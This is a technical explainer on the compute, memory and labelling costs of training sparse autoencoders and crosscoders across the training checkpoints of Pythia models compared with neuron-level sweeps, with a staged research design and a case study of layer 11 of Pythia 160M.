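To count features per neuron throughout a model's training, a researcher would need to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the MLP activations of every layer at every checkpoint. This takes far more computation than scoring the neurons directly. The researcher can roughly estimate how much using only the model's size and a few choices about the SAEs.

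### Operations per token

When a language model with N parameters processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Reading activations therefore costs about 2N operations per token, and one pass gives the activations of every layer. Training the model costs about 6N per token, because computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations as the pass itself. (Both figures leave out some work in the attention layers that grows with the length of the text.)

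An SAE with F latents on activations of d dimensions has about dF encoder weights and dF decoder weights, so training it costs about 6 × 2dF = 12dF operations per token. Each layer needs its own SAE. For C checkpoints, ℓ layers and T tokens per checkpoint, the totals are

$$\text{neuron sweep} = 2N\,C\,T, \qquad \text{SAEs} = C\,T\,(2N + 12\,d\,F\,\ell).$$

The neuron formula leaves out scoring, which adds little compute for simple statistics such as averages. The SAE formula assumes all the SAEs for a checkpoint train at the same time, on the same pass through the model.

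### Pythia 410M in full

Suppose a researcher trains a separate SAE on the residual stream after each of the 24 layers of Pythia 410M, at all 154 checkpoints. The stream has 1,024 dimensions, and each SAE has 32,768 latents. Each SAE trains on 300 million tokens, as many as Xu and colleagues used for their first SAE. The neuron sweep uses 10 million tokens per checkpoint. Pre-training the model used about 300 billion tokens.

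| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the model | 6 × 410M × 300B | 7.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Reading activations for the SAEs | 154 × 300M × 2 × 410M | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Training 3,696 SAEs | 3,696 × 300M × 12 × 1,024 × 32,768 | 4.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Neuron sweep | 154 × 10M × 2 × 410M | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The SAEs require 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations in total, or 66 per cent of pre-training compute. The neuron sweep requires 0.17 per cent, about 380 times less. If the researcher reran the whole model for every SAE instead of sharing the passes, the SAE total would rise to 1.8 times pre-training compute. Stopping each pass at the SAE's layer would reduce this to about 1.2 times.

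With warm starts on Xu and colleagues' schedule, which uses 15 million tokens for most checkpoints, a layer needs 2.6 billion tokens instead of 46 billion. The total compute for all layers falls to 3.6 per cent of that used in pre-training, which is still about 21 times as much as the neuron sweep uses.

The compute needed to train separate SAEs depends heavily on dictionary size and the number of training tokens. The table gives it as a share of pre-training compute.

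| Tokens per SAE | 8,192 latents | 32,768 latents | 131,072 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 7% | 22% | 82% |
| 300 million | 20% | 66% | 247% |
| 1 billion | 68% | 219% | 824% |

These figures are for the residual stream. Each MLP layer in Pythia 410M has 4,096 neurons, four times the width of the stream, so training an SAE on the neurons' activations takes four times as much compute for the same number of latents. With 32,768 latents and 300 million tokens each, the full set of SAEs would take about two and a half times as much compute as pre-training.

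Neuron-level analysis can also require a lot of compute. Switching off each of the model's 98,304 MLP neurons in turn, and measuring the loss on just 10,000 tokens each time, would take 17 per cent of the compute used for pre-training if repeated at every checkpoint. The 0.17 per cent figure covers only scores that a program can calculate from recorded activations.

### Storage and memory

Storing activations avoids running the model again for each SAE, but it takes a lot of disk space. At two bytes per number, 300 million residual-stream vectors from one layer take up about 0.6 terabytes. Storing all 24 layers takes about 15 terabytes for one checkpoint and about 2,300 terabytes for all 154. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) recomputed activations during training for this reason in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*.

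Training the SAEs for all layers together avoids both storage and repeated passes, if the SAEs fit in memory. Each SAE parameter needs about 16 bytes during training, for the weight, its gradient and the Adam optimiser's two running averages. The 24 SAEs for one checkpoint of Pythia 410M therefore need about 26 gigabytes, which fits on one large GPU. For Pythia 6.9B, with 32 layers and the same ratio of latents to dimensions, the SAEs would need about 550 gigabytes, which would require at least seven 80-gigabyte GPUs.

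Neuron scores need much less storage because a program can update running totals for each neuron and throw the activations away. Token entropy is one of the more demanding scores because it needs a total for every pair of neuron and vocabulary token, but those totals take only about 20 gigabytes per checkpoint.

### Reported running times

Xu and colleagues' printed schedule lists 57 checkpoints at one layer, and they trained their warm-started series of SAEs on 1.1 billion tokens in total. Training every SAE from scratch on 300 million tokens would have taken 17.1 billion. They don't give the dictionary size, but their examples include latents numbered above 20,000, so 32,768 is a reasonable guess. At that size, the series would use about 0.18 per cent of pre-training compute, including reading the activations, compared with 2.8 per cent from scratch. A warm-started series at a single layer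 thus takes about as much compute as a neuron sweep across all 24 layers and 154 checkpoints.

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) reports that an SAE run on Pythia 1B took 4.8 hours on one A100 GPU, with 32,768 latents and 1 billion tokens of text. The paper does not state whether a run covers one layer or all 16, so estimates of the time needed to cover every layer at all 154 checkpoints could differ by a factor of 16.

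A 4.8-hour run on an A100 covers either one layer on all 1 billion tokens or 16 layers on about 62 million tokens each. An A100 can do at most about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per hour. By the formulas, one SAE on 1 billion tokens takes 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, including reading, which is 52 per cent of the maximum for 4.8 hours. SAEs for all 16 layers, each on the full billion tokens, would need almost three times that maximum. The 16-layer interpretation is plausible because, in the final phase of the paper's own method, each of the 36 layer transitions in GPT-2 Large gets 27.8 million tokens, which is a billion divided by 36.

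Training SAEs for 154 checkpoints of Pythia 1B would take about 740 A100-hours if each run covers all the layers, or about 11,800 if each run covers only one. At the same speed, pre-training the model would take about 3,100 A100-hours, so the SAEs would take either a quarter as much GPU time as pre-training or nearly four times as much. Pre-training is probably slower because it uses many GPUs that have to exchange data, which would make both ratios somewhat lower.

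The formula may overstate the amount of computation. The GPT-2 Large run took 2.1 hours, so by the formula the GPU ran at 79 per cent of its maximum speed, which is more than most training code achieves. Lawson and colleagues report that their largest SAEs, including those for Pythia 1B, took up to three days on an A100. At their default settings of 131,072 latents and 1 billion tokens from every layer, the formula gives a speed of at least 66 per cent of the GPU's maximum.

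Lawson and colleagues used TopK SAEs, which can be trained with much less arithmetic. Only k of the F latents are active on each token, so the decoder and nearly all the gradients involve only those k. Most of the remaining computation is the encoder's pass over all F latents, so training takes about 2dF operations per token instead of 12dF. With code that fully exploits this, the computation for the full set of SAEs for Pythia 410M would fall from 66 to 15 per cent of that used in pre-training. The saving in time is probably smaller, because GPUs handle scattered memory access less efficiently than large matrix multiplications.

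Other kinds of dictionary take longer to train than a plain SAE. On Pythia 1B, the method of Kaneko and colleagues, which trains each layer's latents to predict those of the next layer, took 7.1 hours. Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers, took 18.2 hours. End-to-end SAEs took 24.8 hours because they learn from the language model's output, so each training step must also compute gradients through the model.

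Larger models require even more compute. The same paper's method took 28.6 hours on eight A100s, or 229 GPU-hours, to run with one seed on the finished version of Mistral 7B. Xu and colleagues list 360 public checkpoints for Amber 7B, a model of similar size. Running the method once on each checkpoint would take about 82,000 GPU-hours.

### Sweeps and repeat seeds

The estimates so far leave out the runs needed to choose settings. Kaneko and colleagues considered four learning rates, four dictionary sizes and three levels for each sparsity setting. For an ordinary SAE with one sparsity setting, trying every combination would take 48 runs. Doing this at one layer of one checkpoint would add about 1 per cent to the 3,696 runs for Pythia 410M, but doing it at every layer of every checkpoint would multiply that total by about 48. Most researchers will have to choose settings at a few checkpoints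 and reuse them at the rest. An early, a middle and a late checkpoint seem a sensible minimum, since settings that suit the finished model may work poorly on an almost untrained one.

One SAE can replace part of the sweep. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, trained a TopK SAE to rebuild activations well with any number of active latents up to 128. The loss averages the error over these numbers:

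$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J}\|x - \hat{x}_j\|^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_j$ uses only the j strongest latents and J is the set of numbers to train for. On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, this SAE matched or beat separate SAEs trained with 32, 64 and 128 active latents. A training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for an ordinary TopK SAE with equally optimised code. A sweep over three levels therefore costs little more than one run.

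A researcher tracking features could therefore repeat the analysis at several values of k without retraining the SAE. But the SAE does not work well at values of k above the largest used in training, and the tests covered only one fully trained model. The whole project, including preliminary experiments, took about 20 GPU-days on H100s, a faster successor to the A100.

Training each SAE with several seeds is harder to avoid, because SAEs with different random starting weights learn different dictionaries. Kaneko and colleagues averaged their results over five seeds. Using five seeds for every SAE in the Pythia 410M example would raise the compute to about three times that of pre-training. Training four extra seeds at only five checkpoints would add 480 SAEs, or 13 per cent, and would still give a baseline for how much dictionaries differ by chance.

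A more consistent method could reduce the need for repeats. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the encoder with a procedure that searches for the best latent activations for each input. Across four vision and language settings, this improved agreement between seeds by 17.6 per cent for dictionary directions and 35.9 per cent for activations, relative to the average of six SAE methods. But each step of the search multiplies by the dictionary twice, which takes about 4dF operations per token. Three steps therefore take as much compute as one SAE training step, and such searches usually need many more. Whether the method takes less compute than training a few ordinary SAEs depends on the number of search steps.

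### Labelling costs more than training

The 3,696 SAEs for Pythia 410M contain a total of 121 million latents. Labelling them by hand at one minute each would take about 2 million hours, or 1,000 working years. Xu and colleagues labelled a random sample of 256 latents to estimate how common each kind of change was. They list the subjectivity and limited scale of hand labelling among their study's limitations.

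Language models are faster, but they still use a lot of compute. For only 50 features per method, Kaneko and colleagues used a model with 72 billion parameters to describe each feature from ten text excerpts, and another with 70 billion to compare the descriptions. Suppose that labelling and checking one latent takes 2,000 tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model. This requires 2,000 × 2 × 70 billion, or 2.8 × 10¹⁴, operations. Training one latent in the Pythia 410M example requires 12 × 1,024 × 300 million, or 3.7 × 10¹², so labelling and checking a latent takes about 76 times as much compute as training it.

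| What the language model labels | Number of labels | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Every latent in every SAE | 121 million | 4,600% |
| 256 latents from each SAE | 0.95 million | 36% |
| Every MLP neuron at every checkpoint | 15 million | 570% |
| Every latent in one crosscoder per layer | 0.79 million | 30% |

A smaller labelling model would lower all these figures in proportion, so neurons would still lose much of their price advantage once every unit needs a description. Neurons with several meanings may also need longer labelling procedures than latents do. A sweep that scores neurons on labelled sentences avoids the expense of describing each unit, because the same sentence labels can be reused for every neuron and checkpoint.

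Crosscoders reduce labeling the most, because each latent needs only one label for all the checkpoints. With warm starts, a latent's label from one checkpoint may be wrong at another. The check that takes the least work is to compare the examples that activate the latent most strongly at each of the two checkpoints, and relabel it only if they differ.

### Ways to save and what they give up

The table applies one saving at a time to the Pythia 410M example, which otherwise costs 66 per cent of pre-training.

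| Change | New cost | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 16 checkpoints instead of 154 | 6.8% | Changes between checkpoints |
| 4 layers instead of 24 | 15% | Layers in between |
| 8,192 latents instead of 32,768 | 20% | Rarer and more specific features |
| 30 million tokens instead of 300 million | 6.6% | Features with too few examples |
| One SAE for all layers, on 12.5 million tokens | 2.7% | Separate dictionaries for each layer |
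| Warm starts | 3.6% | Independence between checkpoints |

Using fewer checkpoints is the simplest way to reduce the work, since every part of it shrinks in proportion. Ge and colleagues found the same broad pattern with 16 checkpoints as with 32, so fewer can be enough to see the main phases of training. However, researchers can't date a change more precisely than the gap between two checkpoints. Wider gaps also make warm starts less useful, because the model changes more between checkpoints and each SAE may need longer training to fit it.

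The savings in computation from dropping layers level off sooner. Training the SAE for one layer of Pythia 410M takes about 4 × 10⁸ operations per token, while a full pass through the model takes about 8 × 10⁸. Going from 24 layers to one therefore reduces the total by a factor of only about 9, unless the researcher stops the pass early. Results from one layer may also be a poor guide to the others. When Lawson and colleagues applied an SAE for the first layer of Pythia 70M to the second layer, it left 38 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 10 per cent for the second layer's own SAE.

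Smaller dictionaries tend to lose rare features because they have too few latents, and shorter training runs tend to lose them because they contain too few examples. A feature that occurs once in a million tokens appears about 300 times in 300 million tokens, 30 times in 30 million, and 15 times in the 15 million used to train a warm-started SAE. The warm-started SAE may already have a suitable latent from an earlier checkpoint, but if the feature is new, it must be learned from those 15 examples. A neuron sweep on 10 million tokens would include the feature about ten times. For studies of rare features, it is better to choose the number of tokens based on how often the features occur before considering the budget.

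### One SAE for all layers

Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE on the residual streams of all layers, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. The encoder and decoder are the same at every layer, so latents keep their directions and don't need to be matched across layers. Compared with training an SAE of the same size for each layer, this also divides the number of latents to store and label by the number of layers.

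Sharing one SAE across layers does not by itself save computation. The shared SAE processes one vector per layer for every token, so on the same text it takes about as much computation as separate SAEs for all the layers, as Lawson and colleagues point out. The saving in the table comes from using one twenty-fourth as much text, so that the shared SAE processes 300 million vectors in total instead of 300 million from each layer.

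On the same text, the shared SAE was only slightly worse than separate ones. In the first five layers of Pythia 70M, the separate SAEs left 6.7 to 13.6 per cent of the variance unexplained, while the shared SAE left 6.9 to 13.7 per cent. The gap was largest in the third layer (12.1 compared with 10.2 per cent). These SAEs were trained on 1 billion tokens, so the comparison doesn't show what happens with much less text. Kaneko and colleagues tested a related design, with one encoder and a separate decoder for each layer. It preserved the model's output less well than separate SAEs did in all eight models.

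On a single token, a shared latent was usually active at only one or a few layers, but the layer differed from token to token. A researcher tracking these latents over training would have to record where each one fires as well as whether it fires. Otherwise, a feature that moves from one layer to another would look unchanged.

Even with this design, counting latents per neuron requires a separate dictionary for each layer, because MLP neurons in different layers don't share a coordinate system. Neuron 5 in one layer has no special relation to neuron 5 in the next, so a decoder direction shared by their MLP layers would have no consistent meaning. Residual-stream vectors from different layers do share a coordinate system, at least approximately, because each layer adds to the same stream.

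### What a crosscoder saves

A crosscoder has an encoder and a decoder for each checkpoint, so on the same text it needs about as many operations as separate SAEs with the same number of latents. It removes the matching step, but matching takes little computation. Correlating two dictionaries of 32,768 latents over 20,000 tokens and pairing them takes roughly 10¹⁴ operations. Doing this for all layers and neighbouring checkpoints of Pythia 410M takes less than a thousandth of the computation needed to train the SAEs. The crosscoder mainly saves the researcher the work of deciding whether the matches are right.

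Memory is a bigger obstacle, because all the encoders and decoders have to train together. Ge and colleagues' main crosscoder for Pythia 160M had 98,304 latents and covered 32 checkpoints of a layer with 768 dimensions. That comes to 2 × 32 × 768 × 98,304, or about 4.8 billion, parameters, roughly 30 times as many as the language model has. At 16 bytes each, these parameters need about 77 gigabytes before counting any activations. The researcher also has to run all 32 checkpoints on every batch or store their activations in advance.

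By the formula, training that crosscoder for a single layer on 800 million tokens took about 11 per cent of the operations needed to pre-train Pythia 160M. Covering all 12 layers in the same way would take about as many operations as pre-training.

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) describes an earlier method for comparing models, the universal SAE, which encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model at each step and uses them to reconstruct those of all the models. With 32 checkpoints in place of models, this would save 31 of the 32 encoder passes and nearly halve the compute needed to train the dictionary. It would still require every decoder pass, as well as the activations of every checkpoint as targets.

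The universal SAE's saving may come with less consistent latents. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested one on two image encoders and a text encoder, and found that only 45 per cent of its latents were active for all three. Their own method forces the same latents to be active for every model, which raised the share to 84 per cent. It also trains each model's latent activations to reconstruct every other model's activations as well as its own. That means nine reconstructions per input for three models, but would mean 1,024 for 32 checkpoints. Forcing the same latents to be active might be practical for tracking a model through training, but computing every reconstruction would not be.

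### When the cost becomes prohibitive

The share of pre-training has a simple approximate form. In a standard transformer, each layer has about 12d² weights, so N is about 12ℓd² if one ignores the vectors for individual tokens. If a dictionary has R latents per dimension, then F = Rd, and training SAEs for all layers costs 12dFℓ = RN operations per token. With D pre-training tokens, the share is

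$$\frac{C\,T\,N\,(R+2)}{6\,N\,D} = \frac{C\,T\,(R+2)}{6\,D}.$$

N cancels out, so the share is about the same for small and large models. With 154 checkpoints, 300 million tokens, R = 32 and 300 billion pre-training tokens, the share is 87 per cent. For Pythia 410M it is lower, at 66 per cent, because about a quarter of the model's parameters are token vectors, which the approximation leaves out.

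A developer that has just trained a model might reasonably compare the SAEs with the cost of pre-training. For outside researchers this comparison can mislead. If the model had trained on 3.9 trillion tokens, as OLMo-2 had by the last checkpoint in the study by Nakagi and colleagues, the share would fall to about 7 per cent, but the SAEs would need exactly as many GPU-hours as before. The limit for a budget of B operations is

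$$C_{\max} = \frac{B}{T\,(2N + 12\,d\,F\,\ell)}.$$

The table assumes a budget of 1,000 A100-hours and covers all 154 checkpoints, with 32 latents per dimension of the residual stream. It also assumes the speed implied by the Pythia 1B run if each token trained one SAE. That speed is about half of the GPU's maximum and probably optimistic for most projects.

| Plan | Pythia 410M | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|
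| Neuron sweep, all layers | 2 hours | 36 hours |
| Warm-started SAEs, one layer | 5 hours | 89 hours |
| Warm-started SAEs, all layers | 46 hours | 960 hours |
| Separate SAEs, all layers | 830 hours | 17,400 hours |

For Pythia 410M, even training separate SAEs would fit within the 1,000 hours if done once, but not if repeated with five seeds. For Pythia 6.9B, training separate SAEs would use up the 1,000 hours after eight checkpoints. Warm starts would barely cover all 154 checkpoints, leaving almost no time for choosing settings, repeating seeds or labelling.

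SAEs on MLP activations reach the limit sooner. With the same number of latents, training warm-started SAEs for every layer of Pythia 6.9B would take about 3,700 hours. The budget would cover at most eight of the 32 layers with one seed.

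## Choosing a method for a given question

Training SAEs everywhere takes hundreds of times as much computation as scoring neurons, so a researcher should first decide whether the question needs an SAE. The table gives a reasonable minimum analysis for each of five common questions.

| Question | Method | Minimum design | Control | Wrong conclusion to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does a known concept become readable? | Linear probe on labelled text | Every early checkpoint, a few hundred balanced examples | The same probe at step 0, on the prompt's words alone, and with shuffled labels | The model uses the concept as soon as a probe can read it |
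| Does average neuron polysemanticity rise or fall? | Count of unrelated concepts per neuron | All MLP neurons, a fixed list of concepts, several training runs | Thresholds from shuffled labels at each checkpoint, and a correction for shared words | Features have separated, when the layer has lost some |
| Which unforeseen features appear? | SAEs before and after | Three SAE seeds at each of two checkpoints | A probe for each new feature at the earlier checkpoint and at step 0 | A feature is new, when the earlier SAE missed it |
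| Does a feature keep its meaning? | Latents' firing patterns on the same text | Independent SAEs at both ends, warm starts in between | Two SAE seeds at one checkpoint | The meaning is the same because the index is |
| Is something unusual happening in a run still under way? | Simple activation statistics | Every layer of each new checkpoint, on a few thousand tokens | Other layers and earlier runs | An ordinary change in the activations is damage |

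### Known concepts

A probe is enough when the concept is already known. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the latents of eight transcoders on labelled concepts in fully trained models, and the neurons did at least as well every time. A probe on the whole layer tests whether the concept can be read from that layer, while a sparse probe tests whether a few neurons are enough to read it.

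The model's outputs are a poor substitute, because they can lag behind what a probe detects. He and colleagues showed that the lag depends partly on training settings. They trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. The gap between a probe and the model's outputs closed by step 1,024 at the normal rate and by step 2,048 at a quarter of that rate. The final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. They ran each setting only once, but a researcher who relied on outputs could have dated the same ability differently in two similar models.

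The scoring rule also affects measured accuracy. At step 512, the models that Yao and colleagues studied always preferred singular verbs, so they got both sentences of a pair right less than 2 per cent of the time. If each sentence were scored separately on a balanced set, the same behaviour would give 50 per cent accuracy.

Each control rules out a different explanation for the probe's accuracy. A probe at step 0 shows what can already be decoded with random weights. A probe trained only on the prompt's words shows whether the words alone are enough to predict the answer, and one trained on shuffled labels shows whether the classifier can fit noise. In the tests by He and colleagues, accuracy with shuffled labels stayed below 0.56. They also kept most prompts that shared a noun together in either the training or the test data, to keep the probe from succeeding by memorising nouns.

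### Average polysemanticity

Testing whether neurons become more specific during training requires counting the concepts each neuron responds to, but that count can also fall because the layer has lost concepts. Suppose the average neuron responds to three of 200 concepts at step 10,000 and to two at the end of training. If a probe on the whole layer can detect 150 concepts at both checkpoints, the neurons have become more specific. If it can detect 150 at first and only 100 at the end, the layer has lost a third of those concepts, which could explain the whole fall. Running both measurements on the same labelled text takes little more work than running one.

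Measurements of polysemanticity should include weak activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a unit's activating examples can be told apart from those of other units. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder latents on their strongest activations, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole activation range. A study that used only the top examples could therefore miss a rise in polysemanticity among the weaker ones.

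One training run is not enough, because runs can differ widely, as those of Pythia 410M did on agreement. The correction for shared word forms in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* also matters more when comparing checkpoints than when studying one, because a change in how strongly neurons respond to word forms would look like a change in polysemanticity.

### New features and changes of meaning

This question requires an SAE, because nobody can write a labelled set for an unforeseen feature. A workable size is 32,768 latents with 32 active on each token, which Inaba and colleagues used for six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter model. The main risk is a false birth, where a feature present at both checkpoints appears to be new at the second because the first SAE missed it. If each SAE finds such a feature with probability p, independently of the others, using one SAE per checkpoint gives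 a false birth with probability p(1 − p), which can be as high as 25 per cent.

With three SAEs at each checkpoint, a researcher can count a feature as new only if none of the earlier three has it and at least two of the later three do. The probability is then

$$(1-p)^3\,p^2\,(3-2p),$$

which never exceeds about 8 per cent. The stricter rule also misses real births. If p is one half, it misses half of them.

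A probe can catch many of the remaining false births. The researcher trains it at the earlier checkpoint to identify the examples that activate the new latent. If it succeeds, the feature was probably already present. But if a probe trained at step 0 also succeeds, the examples may just share words.

To test whether a feature keeps its meaning, the researcher compares firing patterns from independent SAEs trained on the first and last checkpoints, since a crosscoder cannot show this. Two SAEs trained on a single checkpoint provide a baseline. If the closest latents for "firm" in the baseline pair have a correlation of 0.8, a correlation of 0.75 between checkpoints is no evidence of a change, while 0.3 would be good evidence. For a neuron, the researcher can correlate its activations at the two checkpoints directly, without an SAE.

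### A run still under way

Several of the methods described so far need a final checkpoint, so they can't be used on a run in progress. The same is true of the measure in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), which compares a word's vector at each checkpoint with its vector at the last one. These vectors settled after about 100 billion training tokens in Pythia but around 2 trillion in OLMo 3, so a schedule from one model family is a bad guide to another. The best reference is an earlier run with the same architecture and data, followed by the other layers of the same model.

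Three statistics need neither labels nor an SAE. They are the average length of a layer's activation vectors, the largest absolute activation, and the effective rank, which measures how many directions the activations spread over. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation along the i-th principal direction, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank is 10 when variation is spread evenly over ten directions, and about 1.4 when one direction has 90 per cent of the variation and another has 10 per cent.

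### A staged design

A researcher can combine these methods by using the ones that need little compute to decide where to train SAEs. In the first stage, the researcher runs the same text through every checkpoint and records the three statistics for each layer, along with a score for every neuron on every concept.

The second stage is to look for changes between checkpoints. Averaging the absolute change in each neuron's scores works better than comparing average scores, where neurons that gain a concept would cancel out neurons that lose it. Pythia 410M has 24 layers and 153 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, so a threshold that unchanged layers exceed 1 per cent of the time would flag about 37 of the 3,672 comparisons even if no layer had changed. Repeating the sweep on a second sample of text, and keeping only changes that last for several checkpoints, would remove many of these false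 positives.

In the third stage, the researcher trains dictionaries on the last checkpoint before a change, the first one after it, and one much later. Crosscoders are suited to finding when features appear, and independent SAEs to studying changes in meaning. Training a crosscoder on three checkpoints of a billion-parameter model took Bayazit and colleagues about 12 hours on one A100. They chose the checkpoints based on accuracy and activation similarity, and acknowledge that this choice can strongly affect the conclusions.

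The last stage uses probes again. Two SAEs at steps 80,000 and 120,000 cannot show when a feature appeared between them. A probe at each of the 39 checkpoints in between, with the new latent's examples as labels, can date the feature's appearance to within 1,000 steps.

### Layer 11 of Pythia 160M

Stecher and colleagues computed the three statistics at the same checkpoints as their SAEs, so their data show how the first stage would have worked. Layer 11, the last layer of Pythia 160M (counting from 0), lost most of its active latents between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's validation loss kept improving. The table compares the four layers they studied, using the same 0.5 per cent threshold for active latents as before.

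| Layer | Average length | Largest activation | Effective rank | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.8 → 15.7 | 166 → 127 | 257 → 224 | 820 → 916 |
| 5 | 26.8 → 20.4 | 492 → 328 | 47 → 55 | 952 → 772 |
| 8 | 40.1 → 29.1 | 517 → 321 | 78 → 73 | 731 → 568 |
| 11 | 62.0 → 98.8 | 108 → 15 | 84 → 28 | 612 → 39 |

(In the text of the same paper, the fall in active latents is from about 426 to about 37.)

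The statistics that take little compute would have been enough to flag layer 11 without an SAE. Its vectors grew longer while those in the other layers shrank, its largest activation fell sevenfold, and its effective rank fell by two thirds. Computing these statistics takes a few thousand tokens per checkpoint, so it could easily be done during training.

Relying on effective rank alone would have produced false alarms. From step 10,000 onwards, the data cover 16 cases, with four intervals in each of four layers. The effective rank more than halved in five of them, but the number of active latents more than halved only in layer 11 between steps 80,000 and 120,000. In layer 5, for example, the rank fell from 220 to 59 between steps 10,000 and 40,000, while the number of active latents barely changed. Layer 11 of Pythia 410M ended with an effective rank of 6, but its SAE still worked.

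The largest activation was a better signal, because it more than halved in only one of the 16 cases, the event itself. But picking the right statistic is easy after the fact. A fair test would be to fix the rule now and apply it to other training runs. Using the additional Pythia runs with different seeds would also show whether the event recurs.

### What the SAE added

The fall from 612 latents to 39 may mostly reflect a failure of the SAE rather than a loss of features. Stecher and colleagues found that, at the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with their average. An SAE that fits this badly is weak evidence about which features the layer contains.

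They argue that the activations are the cause, not too little SAE training, because ten times as much training data left 38 active latents instead of 37. This control is weaker than it looks, because the larger budget was still only 1.28 million tokens, about a six-thousandth of what Bricken and colleagues used. The extra data also improved the reconstruction, from clearly worse than using the average activation to about as good. However, SAEs trained with the smaller budget kept hundreds of active latents in the other layers, so something about layer 11 must be different.

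The number of latents active at once may be part of the problem. The SAE had to use 32 latents on every token, although by the end of training the activations had an effective rank of only 13. If only 37 latents are ever active, each one fires on about 86 per cent of tokens on average, so none of them can represent anything specific. Training SAEs with four or eight active latents per token would test this and would be more informative than increasing the data again.

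The activations and weights gave the best clue to what happened in the model. By the end of training, 84 per cent of the variation in layer 11 lay in a subspace associated with the unembedding matrix, so the last layer may have reorganised its activations to suit the output. This could be harmless or even useful. Probes for a few dozen known concepts at steps 80,000 and 120,000 would show whether the layer lost any information.

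The SAE analysis did show that anyone who counted feature births and deaths in this layer without checking the reconstruction would have wrongly reported the loss of many features. It did not identify any feature that the model had lost.

Behaviour may also have changed in a way that did not show up in the loss. Kugler (2025), in *Emergent Lexical Semantics in Neural Language Models*, tested text generated by four Pythia models at 30 checkpoints for Martin's law, the tendency of frequent words to have more meanings. The pattern was strongest around step 10,000 and weaker by step 100,000, and the two smallest models, including Pythia 160M, underwent what he calls a catastrophic semantic collapse late in training. The timing is only roughly similar, and nobody has shown that layer 11 is responsible. Generating text from the checkpoints between steps 80,000 and 120,000 would be an easy first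 test.

### Changes that a sweep misses

Layer 11 was an easy case because the whole distribution of activations changed. A layer can also replace one feature with another while its length, rank and average neuron scores stay the same. If the features for dog and Python swap neurons, a table of scores for each neuron and concept shows the swap, provided both concepts are on the list. If neither is, the sweep may miss it.

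Evidence from fully trained models suggests that examining neurons one by one would miss many features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compared latents from an SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with every MLP neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 per cent of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 78 per cent of neurons closely matched at least one latent of a transcoder with about 32,000 latents, and 93 per cent did with about 256,000. This result does not contradict the previous one, because a large dictionary can include a latent for nearly every neuron and still have many more latents that match none. The matching latents fired only about a third as often as their neurons, so they left out much of what those neurons responded to.

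The gap was widest for very specific features. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best unit for each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988, but the text that activated each unit most contained the phrase for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder latents and almost none of the neurons. A sweep could therefore give a high score for a phrase at every checkpoint and fail to show when the layer develops a specific feature for it.

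A few randomly placed SAEs can estimate how much the sweep misses. The researcher picks n of the intervals that the sweep did not flag, each in a randomly chosen layer, and trains two SAE seeds at both ends of each interval. A missed change is one where the checkpoints differ by clearly more than the seeds do. If the SAEs reveal no missed change in any of the n intervals, the share of unflagged intervals with such a change is, with 95 per cent confidence, below

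$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For ten intervals this limit is 26 per cent, and for 30 it is about 10 per cent. A small test can therefore show that the sweep often fails, but not that it rarely fails. Ten intervals require 40 SAEs, about 1 per cent of the number in a full set for Pythia 410M. The sample should include early layers, where very few transcoder latents match neurons.

Both methods could miss some changes, such as when Pythia 1B's agreement neurons switched to a different attention head. Detecting this switch requires interventions like those of Yao and colleagues.

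### Comparing both methods on the same checkpoints

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have scored MLP neurons and trained SAEs on the same layers across training checkpoints. Direct comparisons exist only for finished models. Fereidouni and colleagues applied the same overlap score to hidden-state coordinates and SAE latents. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) reports that latents from SAEs trained on MLP activations were more effective for studying factual knowledge than directions from principal component analysis, independent component analysis or random choice. Neither result shows whether neuron-level and SAE measurements of a change during training would agree.

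Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, come closest to a shared measure. In fully trained Pythia 70M and GPT-2 small models, they scored a neuron's polysemanticity as the number of SAE latents connected to it with a weight above 0.2. They also grouped latents whose descriptions had similar meanings, so that several dog breeds need not count as unrelated features. Amplifying neurons with higher counts changed the models' output more, which suggests that the count reflects something the model uses. But if decoder directions have length 1, a latent can have a weight above 0.2 on at most 24 neurons, so the count misses features spread more thinly across neurons.

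An experiment over training could use the MLP activations of Pythia 160M in an early, a middle and a late layer. Twelve checkpoints would be enough, with step 0 as a baseline and most of the others before step 20,000. Three SAE seeds for each layer and checkpoint make 108 SAEs. Training all of them, with 24,576 latents and 300 million tokens each, would take roughly 50 A100-hours at the speed assumed in the cost estimates.

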